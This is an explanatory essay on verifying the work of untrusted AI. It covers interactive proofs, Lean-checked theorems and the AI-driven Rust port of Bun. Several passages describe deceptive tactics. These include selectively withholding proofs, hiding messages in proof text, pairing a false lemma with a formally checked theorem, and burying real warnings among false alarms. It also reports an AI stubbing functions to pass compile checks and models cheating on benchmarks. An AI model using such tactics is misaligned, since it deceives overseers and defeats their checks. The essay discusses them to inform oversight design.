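*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, a post from August 2022, uses proofs instead of the threats. A pivotal act here is an action that would prevent anyone else from building an unaligned AI. The post begins with an "NP oracle", a boxed AI that gives certificates to a checker, which reports one bit and discards the certificate. If the checker doesn't report a "yes", the AI may still have had a valid certificate and refused to give it.

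To certify a "no", the post uses interactive proofs, in which the checker asks the AI a series of questions. The questions have to be random, because a predictable checker can't confirm anything beyond NP. Carlson (2021) gives a simple textbook example in *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs*. A man tells a colour-blind woman that one of her wallets is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, randomly switches them or leaves them as they are, and asks him which is which. If he can't tell them apart, he has a one-in-two chance of guessing right each time, and after 20 rounds his chance of having fooled her is below one in a million. The test works only if he can't see whether she switches them.

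Random questions can also expose a false claim that something doesn't exist. Suppose a machine has two switches, *x* and *y*, each set to 0 or 1, and it runs only if both are at 1. The product *xy* is then 1 for a setting that works and 0 for any other. Adding up *xy* over all four settings gives the number that work, which is 1. A lying prover claims that the number is 0, and a verifier questions him:

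1. She asks for a formula in *x* that gives the total over both values of *y*, and accepts only a straight line. The true formula is (*x* × 0) + (*x* × 1) = *x*.
2. She puts 0 and 1 into his formula and adds the results, which must match the total he claimed. The true formula gives 0 + 1 = 1 and would expose him, so he has to send a false one, such as 2*x* − 1, which gives −1 + 1 = 0.
3. She picks a random whole number from 0 to 100, say 37, and works out the true value at *x* = 37 herself. It is 37, but his formula gives 73, so she rejects his claim.

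Two different straight lines cross at most once, so any false line he sends goes undetected for at most one of her 101 possible numbers. A real switch can't be set to 37, but using numbers like this makes the check strong, because a false formula can match the true one at 0 or at 1 but not at many other numbers as well.

With 100 switches, the third step would be too much work for the verifier, because she would have to add up 2<sup>99</sup> settings. Instead she fixes the first switch at her random number and makes the prover justify his value there by repeating the steps for the second switch, and so on. As Carlson explains for a similar counting problem, a prover who lies about the hard case must keep lying about easier and easier ones. Eventually every switch has a number, and the verifier can calculate the last value herself. If all the formulas are straight lines and she draws her numbers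 from a trillion possibilities, a lying prover's chance of escaping detection is at most one in ten billion. More complicated problems give curves, which can cross in more places, but she can compensate by drawing from a larger range of numbers.

Adi Shamir proved that two classes of problems, IP and PSPACE, are the same. *IP* is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers a polynomial-time verifier can confirm by questioning a prover. *PSPACE* is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP and co-NP, because a computer can try every possible certificate in turn and reuse the same memory. A true claim that no timetable exists therefore always has an interactive proof. PSPACE also includes questions about perfect play in many games generalised to boards of any size.

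The 2022 post calls an AI that answers in this way an "IP oracle". It can certify both "yes" and "no" at each step of a bit-by-bit search, and people can ask for the shortest certificate, or the first in dictionary order if several are equally short. Only one answer satisfies that request, so the AI has no choice about what to return.

According to the post, such an oracle could clearly find proofs, write software and design hardware to a specification, find security holes and break codes. The post doesn't classify any of these as pivotal, and predicts that news of them would draw more investment into AI. Some of them would also be dangerous in the wrong hands, even if the answers were honest. Designs for molecular machines would be pivotal, but the post leaves open whether anyone could specify them mathematically.

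### The prover's work

IP = PSPACE guarantees that the verifier's work is manageable, but not that the prover's is. In 2010, Oscar_Cunningham suggested asking a genie to prove that its answer was the shortest possible. Christiano expected that 100 smart people could prove the Riemann hypothesis in 100 years, but he doubted they could show that they had found the shortest proof, because they would have to rule out every shorter one. An AI may therefore be able to certify the "yes" answers in a search but not the "no" answers, in which case the search stalls even if the AI is willing to help.

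Czerner, Krauss and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations*, measured the prover's work for satisfiability. The original interactive protocol essentially makes the prover try every combination of values, which for 250 variables means more than 10<sup>75</sup>. Their system, ResCertify, starts from a contradiction that a solver has already derived. On formulas with up to 250 variables, the provers did about 150 times as much work as an ordinary solver, and the verifier ran several orders of magnitude faster than a conventional checker.

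ResCertify gets this speed by using two provers that can't exchange information. The provers are allowed to agree on a strategy in advance, so two AIs would gain nothing by predicting each other's plans as the genies might. To cheat, they would need to find out what the verifier had asked the other. The verifier can't check that they are unable to do this, and Czerner and colleagues warn that protocols of this kind aren't suitable where security matters. An earlier protocol from the same line of work needs only one prover, but relies on an older solving method that produces much longer refutations.

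A conventional certificate for "no" is often short enough to use. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) extends z3, an automatic solver, to write a certificate whenever it answers that a set of conditions can't all be met. If z3 can't justify a step, it must mark a "hole", which always fails the check. An answer that relies on an assumption missing from the original question doesn't count as certified either.

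*LLM2Cert* (2026) has a language model propose certificates and accepts one only after a solver or proof checker confirms every condition. The statement to be proved stays fixed, so the model can't replace it with an easier one. Some of the confirmations are "unsatisfiable" results from a solver, so anyone who distrusts the solver would want certificates for those too.

### What silence can convey

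A certificate cannot force an AI to answer. Suppose engineers have two control programs and ask an AI to prove that either one meets its specification. The AI could prove both, but it proves only the second, so the engineers install that one. The proof is sound, but the AI has still made the decision for them. With 20 requests that it could fulfil, an AI can choose among more than a million patterns of answers and refusals.

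*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* calls this a potentially fatal obstacle and suggests two defences. People could give problems of varying difficulty to several AIs and stop using any that seem to be holding back. This depends on how well people can judge the difficulty of each problem, and AIs that coordinate could all refuse the same ones. People could also decide in advance which question will follow each possible response. The AI could then choose only among branches that people had already considered, but people would have to plan the whole project before learning anything from it.

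### Models trained to prove their answers

The AIs in these proposals were hypothetical, but researchers have since trained models to act as provers. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) defines a "Self-Proving" model as one that gives an answer and then convinces a fixed, hand-written verifier that the answer is correct. Researchers can train such a model by having it imitate records of successful exchanges, or by letting it attempt exchanges and reinforcing the ones that the verifier accepts.

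Amit and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots, to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer. The certificate for such an answer can be very short. For 91 and 21, the answer is 7 and the certificate is 91 − (4 × 21) = 7. Any number that divides both 91 and 21 must also divide 7, so this one line of arithmetic proves the absence of a larger common divisor.

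The verifier's soundness holds for every question and against every prover, even one with unlimited computing power that knows exactly how the verifier works. The model's success rate is only an average over a given range of questions. If the model convinces the verifier on 99% of them, and the verifier accepts a wrong answer at most one time in a million, then at least 98.9999% of the model's answers are correct. But an unaligned model could deliberately fail on the 1% of questions where withholding a proven answer helps it most, and those failures would look like ordinary ones.

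Other researchers also train the verifier, or use a language model as the verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) contrasts its learned verifiers with the hand-crafted ones in earlier work. According to Zhang and colleagues, Kirchner and others found that this kind of training also made solutions easier for people to check under time pressure. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), one model solves the problem and a second rewrites the solution to make it easier to check, without changing the answer.

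*Trust but Verify* (2026) uses off-the-shelf language models as both prover and verifier. In theory, if a false claim has a one-half chance of surviving each round, its chance of surviving ten rounds is less than one in a thousand. The paper doesn't claim this guarantee for its own verifier, because a language model near the limit of its ability can miss a flawed argument. It tests only whether the verdicts separate reliable answers from unreliable ones in practice. Extra rounds also don't protect against a prover that has found a type of flaw its verifier consistently misses.

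### Stating the question

The hand-written verifiers all need a question with an exact mathematical meaning, and few of the things people want from an AI can be stated that precisely. The 2022 post calls this the main obstacle to using its oracle for alignment. Removing the AI's freedom to choose among answers doesn't get around it, because most answers that meet a careless specification may be harmful. Christiano warned that almost all cancer cures might also wipe out humanity, in which case even a cure that the genie had no part in choosing would probably be fatal.

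Carlson proposes using interactive proofs to show that an AGI is safe. One suggestion is to represent the rules of its control system as prime numbers, so that methods from number theory apply. Proving safety requires a formal representation of "safe", and Carlson acknowledges that the field has no precise definition. A proof can easily miss the property people care about. The wallet test, for example, establishes only that the man can tell the wallets apart. If both are red and one has a scratch, he will pass every round by looking for the scratch.

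The same problem affects proofs about how well an AI performs. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) notes that most work on verifiable machine learning proves that someone computed an evaluation correctly. Such a proof provides little information about the model if its owner could influence the result by choosing the data or measure. The paper therefore develops proofs of statistical claims about the model itself, though people still have to decide which claims matter.

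Christiano originally hoped to ask a boxed AI for the design of a friendly AI and a proof of its friendliness that a computer could check. In the discussion of *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, he argued that a superintelligence might well find such a proof if people had a formal language that could express what friendliness means. He conceded that finding that language might be as hard as the original problem.

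## A theorem proved in a form a computer can check

Formal languages can already express many of the things mathematicians care about, and a computer can check every step of a proof written in one. AI companies have begun to publish results in this form. But someone still has to make sure that the formal theorem is the one people meant, and many AI-written proofs exist only in ordinary prose, which no computer can check in the same way.

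### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The manuscripts, which form 372 groups of related results, include claimed proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open question in theoretical computer science, and of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis.

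About 42% of the main results have machine-checkable versions, written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned of possible flaws in the rest and called the manuscripts "raw research data".

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a statement. The company says it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Infobae, citing Scientific American, instead credits experts with finding the error.

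Mathematicians have only begun to sort through the rest. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field of number theory and thought only seven were relevant, and just one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but also expects errors, possibly serious, and worries most about the proofs without a Lean version. In late November Infobae still called the results on open problems "possible" advances.

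### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in its own formal language. A simple example is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. In words, if *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n*, then *a* + *b* = 2(*m* + *n*), which is even. The same theorem and proof in Lean look like this:

```
theorem even_sum (a b : ℕ)
    (ha : ∃ m, a = 2 * m) (hb : ∃ n, b = 2 * n) :
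    ∃ k, a + b = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. The symbol ℕ stands for the whole numbers from 0 up, and ∃ means "there exists". The statement assumes that *a* and *b* are each twice some number, and claims that *a* + *b* is too. The last three lines are the proof. The first two call the halves of *a* and *b* *m* and *n*. The third uses *m* + *n* as the number *k* and calls `omega`, a built-in procedure for simple arithmetic, to confirm that *a* + *b* is twice *k*.

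Lean expands these three lines into a complete proof, in which every step follows from a fixed set of rules. A small program called the kernel then checks that proof. If a fault in `omega` produces a wrong step, the kernel rejects it. The kernel also rejects mistakes by whoever wrote the proof, whether a student or a hostile AI. If an AI offered *m* + *n* + 1 as *k*, the arithmetic would fail and the theorem would remain unproved.

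The kernel can have faults, and AI models have occasionally got invalid proofs accepted because of bugs in checking software. People can reduce this risk by running the same proof through a second, independently written kernel. An AI would then have to find an invalid proof that both kernels accept.

Users also have to accept some axioms, the assumptions from which all proofs start. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) discusses a smaller OpenAI release from August 2026, whose proofs rest on three standard axioms. An AI could cheat by adding an axiom, such as the theorem it was supposed to prove, or by using the keyword `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean accepts in place of a missing step. Neither trick is hard to catch, because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and the list includes any use of `sorry`.

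No program can confirm that the statement means what people wanted, so a person has to read it. This is far less work than reading the proof. For the August release, noze counts twelve formal statements to read in place of a 249-page paper. However, each statement uses definitions, which may use further definitions. Mathematicians have examined the definitions in Lean's shared library for years, but if an AI has written its own definition of, say, a "smooth flow", a person has to read that too.

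### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Paul Erdős and Ernst Straus conjectured in 1948 that for every whole number *n* from 2 up, 4/*n* is the sum of three fractions with 1 on top. For example, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. The conjecture resisted proof for decades, but a careless translator can make it trivial:

```
theorem erdos_straus (n : ℕ) (h : 2 ≤ n) :
    ∃ x y z : ℕ, 0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ 0 < z ∧
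      4 / n = 1 / x + 1 / y + 1 / z
```

This looks like the conjecture, but it treats every number as a whole number. Lean rounds down when it divides whole numbers, so 4/5 and 1/2 both come out as 0. For any *n* above 4, an AI can set *x*, *y* and *z* to 2, and the equation becomes 0 = 0 + 0 + 0. The cases 2, 3 and 4 are just as easy. The kernel would rightly accept a proof of a few lines, but that proof would show nothing about the real conjecture. To fix the statement, the translator has to make Lean treat the numbers as fractions.

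This is a pure case of the specification gap, because the proof itself has no flaw. People can look for such gaps by testing a statement on cases they understand. Here they would notice that Lean accepts 2, 2 and 2 as a solution for *n* = 5, although 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 is 3/2, not 4/5.

A statement can also go wrong if its assumptions contradict each other. For example, anything claimed of every whole number that is both below 3 and above 5 is true, because there are no such numbers. The contradiction is easy to miss when a theorem has twenty technical assumptions. People can guard against this by asking the AI for an example that meets all the assumptions and a Lean proof that it does.

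Misstatements are common even when nobody intends them. One public collection has 2,615 formal statements, more than a thousand of them open conjectures, and its maintainers studied 291 misstatements they had fixed. Some were mistranslations, and others arose because the source left something unspecified or was wrong. If each fix was to a different statement, about one in nine had been wrong at some point, and the count leaves out any errors nobody has noticed yet.

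A formal statement can also be a faithful translation of a different question from the one people have in mind. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the most famous problems in mathematics is whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), OpenAI announced in September 2026 that about ten thousand AI agents had proved that it can if a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Most people mean the version without such a force, which the proof doesn't settle. Nobody hid this, and OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize for the problem. But someone who heard only that a computer had checked a proof of "the Navier–Stokes problem" would probably think the proof covers more than its formal statement does.

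### When the Lean proof differs from the paper

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof both as an ordinary paper and in Lean. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean version doesn't confirm the paper.

Bastounis and colleagues begin with a school-level theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is −1 or more. They wrote a faulty proof that factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 this gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. They asked ChatGPT to write the proof in Lean, and it returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted it, which showed that the theorem was true, but the proof they had submitted was still wrong.

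This happens because the AI drafts a Lean proof using the written argument as a guide, then revises it until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this process tests whether the final proof follows the original reasoning. If the original contains a mistake, the AI has to depart from it to succeed.

One estimate in OpenAI's paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and so is weaker. The Lean bound on the effect of pressure also differs from the paper's in both its formula and its argument. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs.

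None of this weakens the theorem that Lean checked, but it matters to anyone who uses the rest of the paper. A mathematician who uses the four-derivative estimate in other work relies on a claim that this Lean code doesn't support. If an AI wanted to mislead readers, it could put a false lemma in a paper, prove the main theorem in Lean without using it, and let readers assume that the check covered the lemma too.

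Translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't solve the problem, because someone would have to check that translation too. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithfully translating mathematical text is, in general, harder than deciding whether programs halt, partly because whether a phrase means anything can depend on a hard computational question. For example, "the number of steps before this program stops" refers to a number only if the program stops. This is a worst-case result, and most theorems contain no such phrases. People can also send back a statement they can't interpret and ask for a plainer one, just as they can with a program when they can't tell whether it halts.

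### Checking a proof in prose

More than half of the main results in OpenAI's October release had no Lean version, so people can check them only by reading. Experts usually take months or years to review major results, as International Business Times notes. If a specialist needed just 40 hours for each of the 372 groups of results, checking them all would take about 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work. At three hours per result, the model would have needed about 1,100 hours to produce one for every group.

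The writing makes the results harder to check. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have thrown it "straight into the bin". The mathematician also asked a publicly available OpenAI model about the release, and its answer described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". That might be right, or the weaker model might have failed to follow the argument. Without a Lean proof, people have to work out for themselves whether the result is correct.

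A small trial in February 2026 gives some idea of how often plausible proofs are wrong. The First Proof challenge posed ten research-level problems whose answers are hard to judge without expert review, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten. After feedback from experts, the company thought at least five of the attempts were probably correct, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. Experts judged another attempt wrong, though OpenAI had earlier been confident in it, and several were still under review. Ten problems are too few for a reliable error rate, and models have improved a great deal since. Still, the trial shows that a wrong proof can convince the people who built the model, even when nothing suggests that the model was trying to fool them.

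A deceptive AI could put a mistake where referees seldom look, such as a routine calculation that the paper leaves to the reader, and a longer proof has more such places. OpenAI says its model has also proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of modern physics, has a sound mathematical basis. The proof runs to 1,147 pages. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI is keeping it private while five physicists decide what to do with it, and that they want to be convinced it is correct before releasing it. At ten pages a day, each of them would need almost four months to read it once.

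Turning a proof into Lean now seems quick compared with finding it, at least for an AI company. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that the Navier–Stokes agents took 88 hours to find their proof and another 17 to write and check the Lean version. In October OpenAI's models produced a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain problems take to solve. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026) reports that the Lean version was ready a day later. OpenAI had good reason to formalise these prominent results, so they may not be typical.

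According to Infobae, Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, said OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. If an AI might be trying to deceive its users, there is a good case for going further and treating every result without a formal proof as unproved. This would set aside some true theorems, but the AI could try again, and experts could still read any that seemed worth the effort.

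### What an untrusted AI can still do

If people write a formal statement themselves, read every definition in it, and check the AI's proof with two independent kernels, even a very capable and hostile AI has almost no way to get a false theorem past them. Few other requests offer this much protection. But this protection covers only the theorem, and an AI can influence people in other ways.

The text of the proof is one of them, because an AI can hide a message in its wording. Christiano's remedy of keeping the proof hidden works if people only need to know that a theorem is true. Mathematicians usually also want to know why it is true, so they have to read an explanation that the kernel hasn't checked.

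Lean also doesn't test whether a result is new or important. Scientific American reports that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results in OpenAI's August release used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had said that nobody had made progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade. An AI could use a similar misdescription to make a minor theorem seem important, or to make itself seem more capable than it is.

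An AI may gain more influence by choosing which theorems to prove than through any of this. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions in the October release, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed. They suggested that the model had posed them itself, and Infobae reports that OpenAI didn't answer when asked about this. An AI that picks its own questions can steer research with true theorems alone, for instance by proving results that make one approach look promising and leaving a better one unexplored. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. The list would show where the model had produced nothing, and people could give those problems to other systems to see whether they do better.

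## A piece of software

People can check a program by running it, which they can't do with an opinion or a plan. But they can try only a small share of the inputs it may receive, and for most programs nobody has written down exactly what counts as correct. How much a dishonest AI could hide from them therefore depends on the kind of coding help they ask for.

### From rewriting code to writing it

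Barstad ranked coding requests by how much room they leave the AI to misbehave. He considered it relatively safe to ask for a program to be rewritten without changing what it does, for example to make it faster or easier to read. The AI would also have to prove that the behaviour stays the same, using small steps that each follow a rule people find obvious. People and other AI systems would then try to find flaws in the rules by looking for two pieces of code that the rules treat as equivalent but that give different outputs, or use very different amounts of time or memory.

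Suppose a program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to *n* one at a time, and an AI replaces this with the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Both give 0 when *n* is 0. When *n* goes up by one, the first version's total goes up by *n* + 1, and so does the formula's, because (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/2 − *n*(*n* + 1)/2 = *n* + 1. The two versions therefore agree for every *n*.

That proof is about numbers that can be any size, but computers often store numbers in a fixed amount of space. One common format can't hold a number above 2,147,483,647. For *n* = 50,000, the total is 1,250,025,000, which fits, and the old version computes it correctly. The new version fails because its formula first multiplies 50,000 by 50,001, and the result, 2,500,050,000, is too large. A useful proof has to describe numbers as the machine stores them.

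Asking an AI to rewrite an existing program is fairly safe because the old program serves as the specification, so nobody has to write a new specification. However, the rewrite will also keep every fault of the original.

Barstad thought that asking an AI to point out bugs leaves it somewhat more room to mislead, and suggested limiting how it may answer. It might write no text and only highlight a passage of code or give an input that makes the program fail, which a person can then try. The AI can still choose which bugs to mention, and the dispute over absence claims applies to the ones it leaves out.

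New code gives the AI the most freedom of the three, especially if the request is vague. Barstad suggested asking for several versions that differ in speed, readability and how easily people can prove things about them, and choosing among them. He also assumed that people would run the code under the same confinement as the AI. A program that people install on millions of computers is riskier to accept.

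### The port of Bun

The most common check on software is a test, which runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A recent project on Bun shows how much tests alone can achieve. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and people download it about 22 million times a month. It was originally written in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and it suffered from crashes and memory leaks. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many mistakes in managing memory.

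In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026), who created Bun, describes how he had Anthropic's Claude translate all 535,496 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026, with about 64 copies working at a time. This would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He has an interest in the result, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and he now works there.

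The port was unusually easy to test. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, and don't depend on the language Bun itself is written in, so the same tests could run against the old and new versions. Willison (2026) considers this crucial to the project. On Linux the suite has 60,624 tests, which make almost 1.4 million comparisons. At first 972 test files failed on Bun's test servers, and two days later 23 did. Sumner accepted the port once every test passed on every platform, after confirming that the tests were really running.

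Claude sometimes passed the intermediate checks in ways that weren't intended. When told to get all the parts to compile, it replaced some of the functions that wouldn't compile with stubs, which are stand-ins that compile but do nothing. This met the literal instruction. Sumner also noticed long comments in the code justifying workarounds. He told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem went away within hours. There is no sign that Claude was trying to deceive anyone.

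### What the tests missed

By July, Bun's developers had found and fixed 19 faults that the port had introduced. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. One involved an assertion, a line that checks whether something the programmer expects is true. In Zig, the code inside Bun's assertion ran in every version of the program. The Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler removes from the released program, along with any code inside it. This assertion contained a step that added a file to a list of files to reload, so the released program skipped that step, although everything worked in the developers' own copies.

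Another fault came from a placeholder number Claude had put in. It reduced the number of file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects hit the new limit. Only a test with more than 270,000 file names would have revealed the fault.

The tests could also fail good code. One test gave Bun a configuration file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected an error, because reading it used to exhaust a certain part of memory. The Rust version used less memory per level and could read the file, so it failed the test even though the program had improved.

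Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, thinks people trust the tests far too much. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks how a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig code could catch the bugs in a million lines of unreviewed Rust. This is a strong argument against the claim that the new code is free of bugs, but a weaker one against the claim that it behaves like the old code, because a faithful port should keep the old bugs too. At least one old bug, an off-by-one indexing mistake, did carry over. But the 19 new faults show that the tests couldn't fully establish even that the two versions behave alike. "Unreviewed" is also too strong, since Sumner read a lot of the code and AI reviewers went over all of it.

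According to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, critics also say that the port included test changes that let the Rust version pass. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, but this doesn't rule out edits. If an AI can edit both a program and its tests, passing the tests means little unless people check every change to them as carefully as they check the program.

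Rust's compiler provided a second check, but it has gaps as well. Programmers can mark passages as `unsafe`, which lets them do things the compiler can't verify, such as calling a library in another language. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 uses of unsafe code a week after the port. Elsewhere the compiler should rule out certain memory errors, but a mistake in one unsafe passage can undo that guarantee for code that looks safe. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) describes a report of such a mistake, which appeared within days of the port. A function hid how long a piece of memory would stay valid, so ordinary code could keep using the memory after it became invalid. The whole test suite had passed despite this fault.

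Bun's developers also patched 36 security problems in the week of the port, according to *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026). It isn't clear how many of these were already in the Zig version.

### Use as a further test

The port has held up fairly well in use. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has run on it since 17 June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. Willison found the new version number and the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code, so the port was in use on a large scale.

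Prisma, a company that runs other people's programs on Bun, reran a script that had exposed a memory leak. The old version of Bun passed 900 mebibytes of memory after about 96 rounds, while the new one never went above about 118 in 4,096 rounds. Prisma's report is useful because it comes from outside Anthropic, although it covers only the faults Prisma already knew about.

Bun published the first stable release of its Rust version on 20 August, more than three months after the port (Bun, 2026). Some later faults are unrelated to the translation, such as a naming error that Bun traces to version 1.4.1 and fixed in version 1.4.2.

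Millions of users will find bugs that no test suite catches, but only by running into them. That is tolerable when the bug is a crash that someone can fix the next day, but not when it leaks passwords. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, thinks others can repeat the port if they have an extremely thorough test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well. Most people who ask an AI for software have neither, and those who ask for something new don't have an old version to compare it with.

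All the known faults in the port look like honest mistakes, so their number is a poor guide to what a deceptive AI could get past the same tests.

### Tests that measure the wrong thing

Bun's developers had years to improve their tests. Benchmarks, which compare AI systems on a fixed set of tasks, often rely on tests written for another purpose. SWE-bench gives an AI problems from real open-source projects and checks its fixes with tests from those projects. OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a version that human programmers had already screened, and found at least 59.4% of them flawed, typically because the tests reject correct solutions. It had picked problems that models often failed to solve, so the share in the whole benchmark is probably lower. OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, and found flaws in about 30% of its problems.

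A test that rejects good code is incomplete, in the sense used for proofs. This kind of error can be dangerous, even though it seems less so than accepting bad code. Suppose the request is only to "report an error if the file is missing", but the test accepts just one exact error message. An AI can pass only if it guesses the wording or has seen the answer before. Developers who train or choose models by their scores on such a test will favour the ones that are good at working out what the test accepts.

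The opposite problem is code that passes when it shouldn't. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR gave three horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the result depends on how it scores attempts in which the model cheated. Suppose a model passes the tests on 60 tasks out of 100, but cheated on 20 of those 60. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure, and 50% if the evaluators leave out the 20 tasks. Evaluators can make these corrections only for cheating they notice.

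Even when an AI doesn't cheat on the tests, code that passes them may not be good enough to use. In 2025 METR gave an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from large open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR's researchers read the passing code and judged none of it ready to use. Typical problems were missing tests, poor documentation and code that would be hard to maintain. In 2026 METR asked maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review AI-written fixes that had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half.

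These rejections are mostly about quality and are weak evidence about danger. The models in both studies are also well behind current ones. But the rejections show that code can pass its tests without satisfying an expert reader, and that checking whether it would satisfy one takes a person's time.

### Reading the code

In a code review, someone other than the author reads a change before the project accepts it. Review can catch problems that no test covers, because a reader can ask what the code would do in a situation nobody has tried. But it is slow. The port added about a million lines to Bun. At 400 lines an hour, which is fast for careful reading, one person would need 2,500 hours to read them, or more than a year of full-time work.

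Sumner therefore gave most of the reading to Claude. For each change, one copy wrote the code and at least two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the change, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong and find out why. Sumner then checked whether they were catching real differences between the Zig and Rust code, and compared many files side by side himself.

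In one case, the new code passed a piece of memory to a library and then released it immediately, before the library had finished with it. The library would have kept using the invalid memory and then released it a second time. The code compiled and looked plausible, but an AI reviewer caught the error.

Sumner chose this example from among the reviewers' successes, so it doesn't show how often they failed. The authors and reviewers were also copies of the same model. Working in a separate conversation keeps a reviewer from simply accepting the author's reasoning, but the reviewer may still have the same blind spots.

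The amount of code to review has kept growing since the port. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) counted 1,277 open pull requests (proposed changes awaiting approval) from Bun's AI account on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July, an increase of about 67 a day. By the second half of August, the project as a whole had more than 5,000, according to Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*. In one month, the AI account had made about 15,800 changes and Sumner 790.

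Both writers are critical of the project, and a long queue doesn't prove that anyone is accepting changes without reading them. It may mean that people are being careful. But at 15 minutes each, 5,000 proposals would take one reviewer about 31 weeks, and new ones would arrive meanwhile. People in that position have to leave most proposals waiting, read them faster, or let an AI decide.

### AI critics and false alarms

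An AI critic can help by showing reviewers where to look. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to critique code. They tested it partly on subtle bugs that people had planted in AI-written programs, much as Leike suggests. The model caught more bugs than human contractors paid to review code. On naturally occurring mistakes, reviewers preferred the model's critique to a human one 63% of the time.

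The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and raised fewer false alarms. So people still helped in 2024, mainly by rejecting the critic's false reports.

False alarms matter more when serious flaws are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes contain a serious flaw, and a critic flags 90% of those but also 10% of the sound ones. It flags 18 bad changes and 98 good ones, so only about one alarm in six is real. A reviewer who has just dismissed five false alarms may well dismiss the sixth, even if it is real. A critic that shares the author's hidden aims could exploit this by burying a real warning among dozens of trivial ones, and still claim to have reported it.

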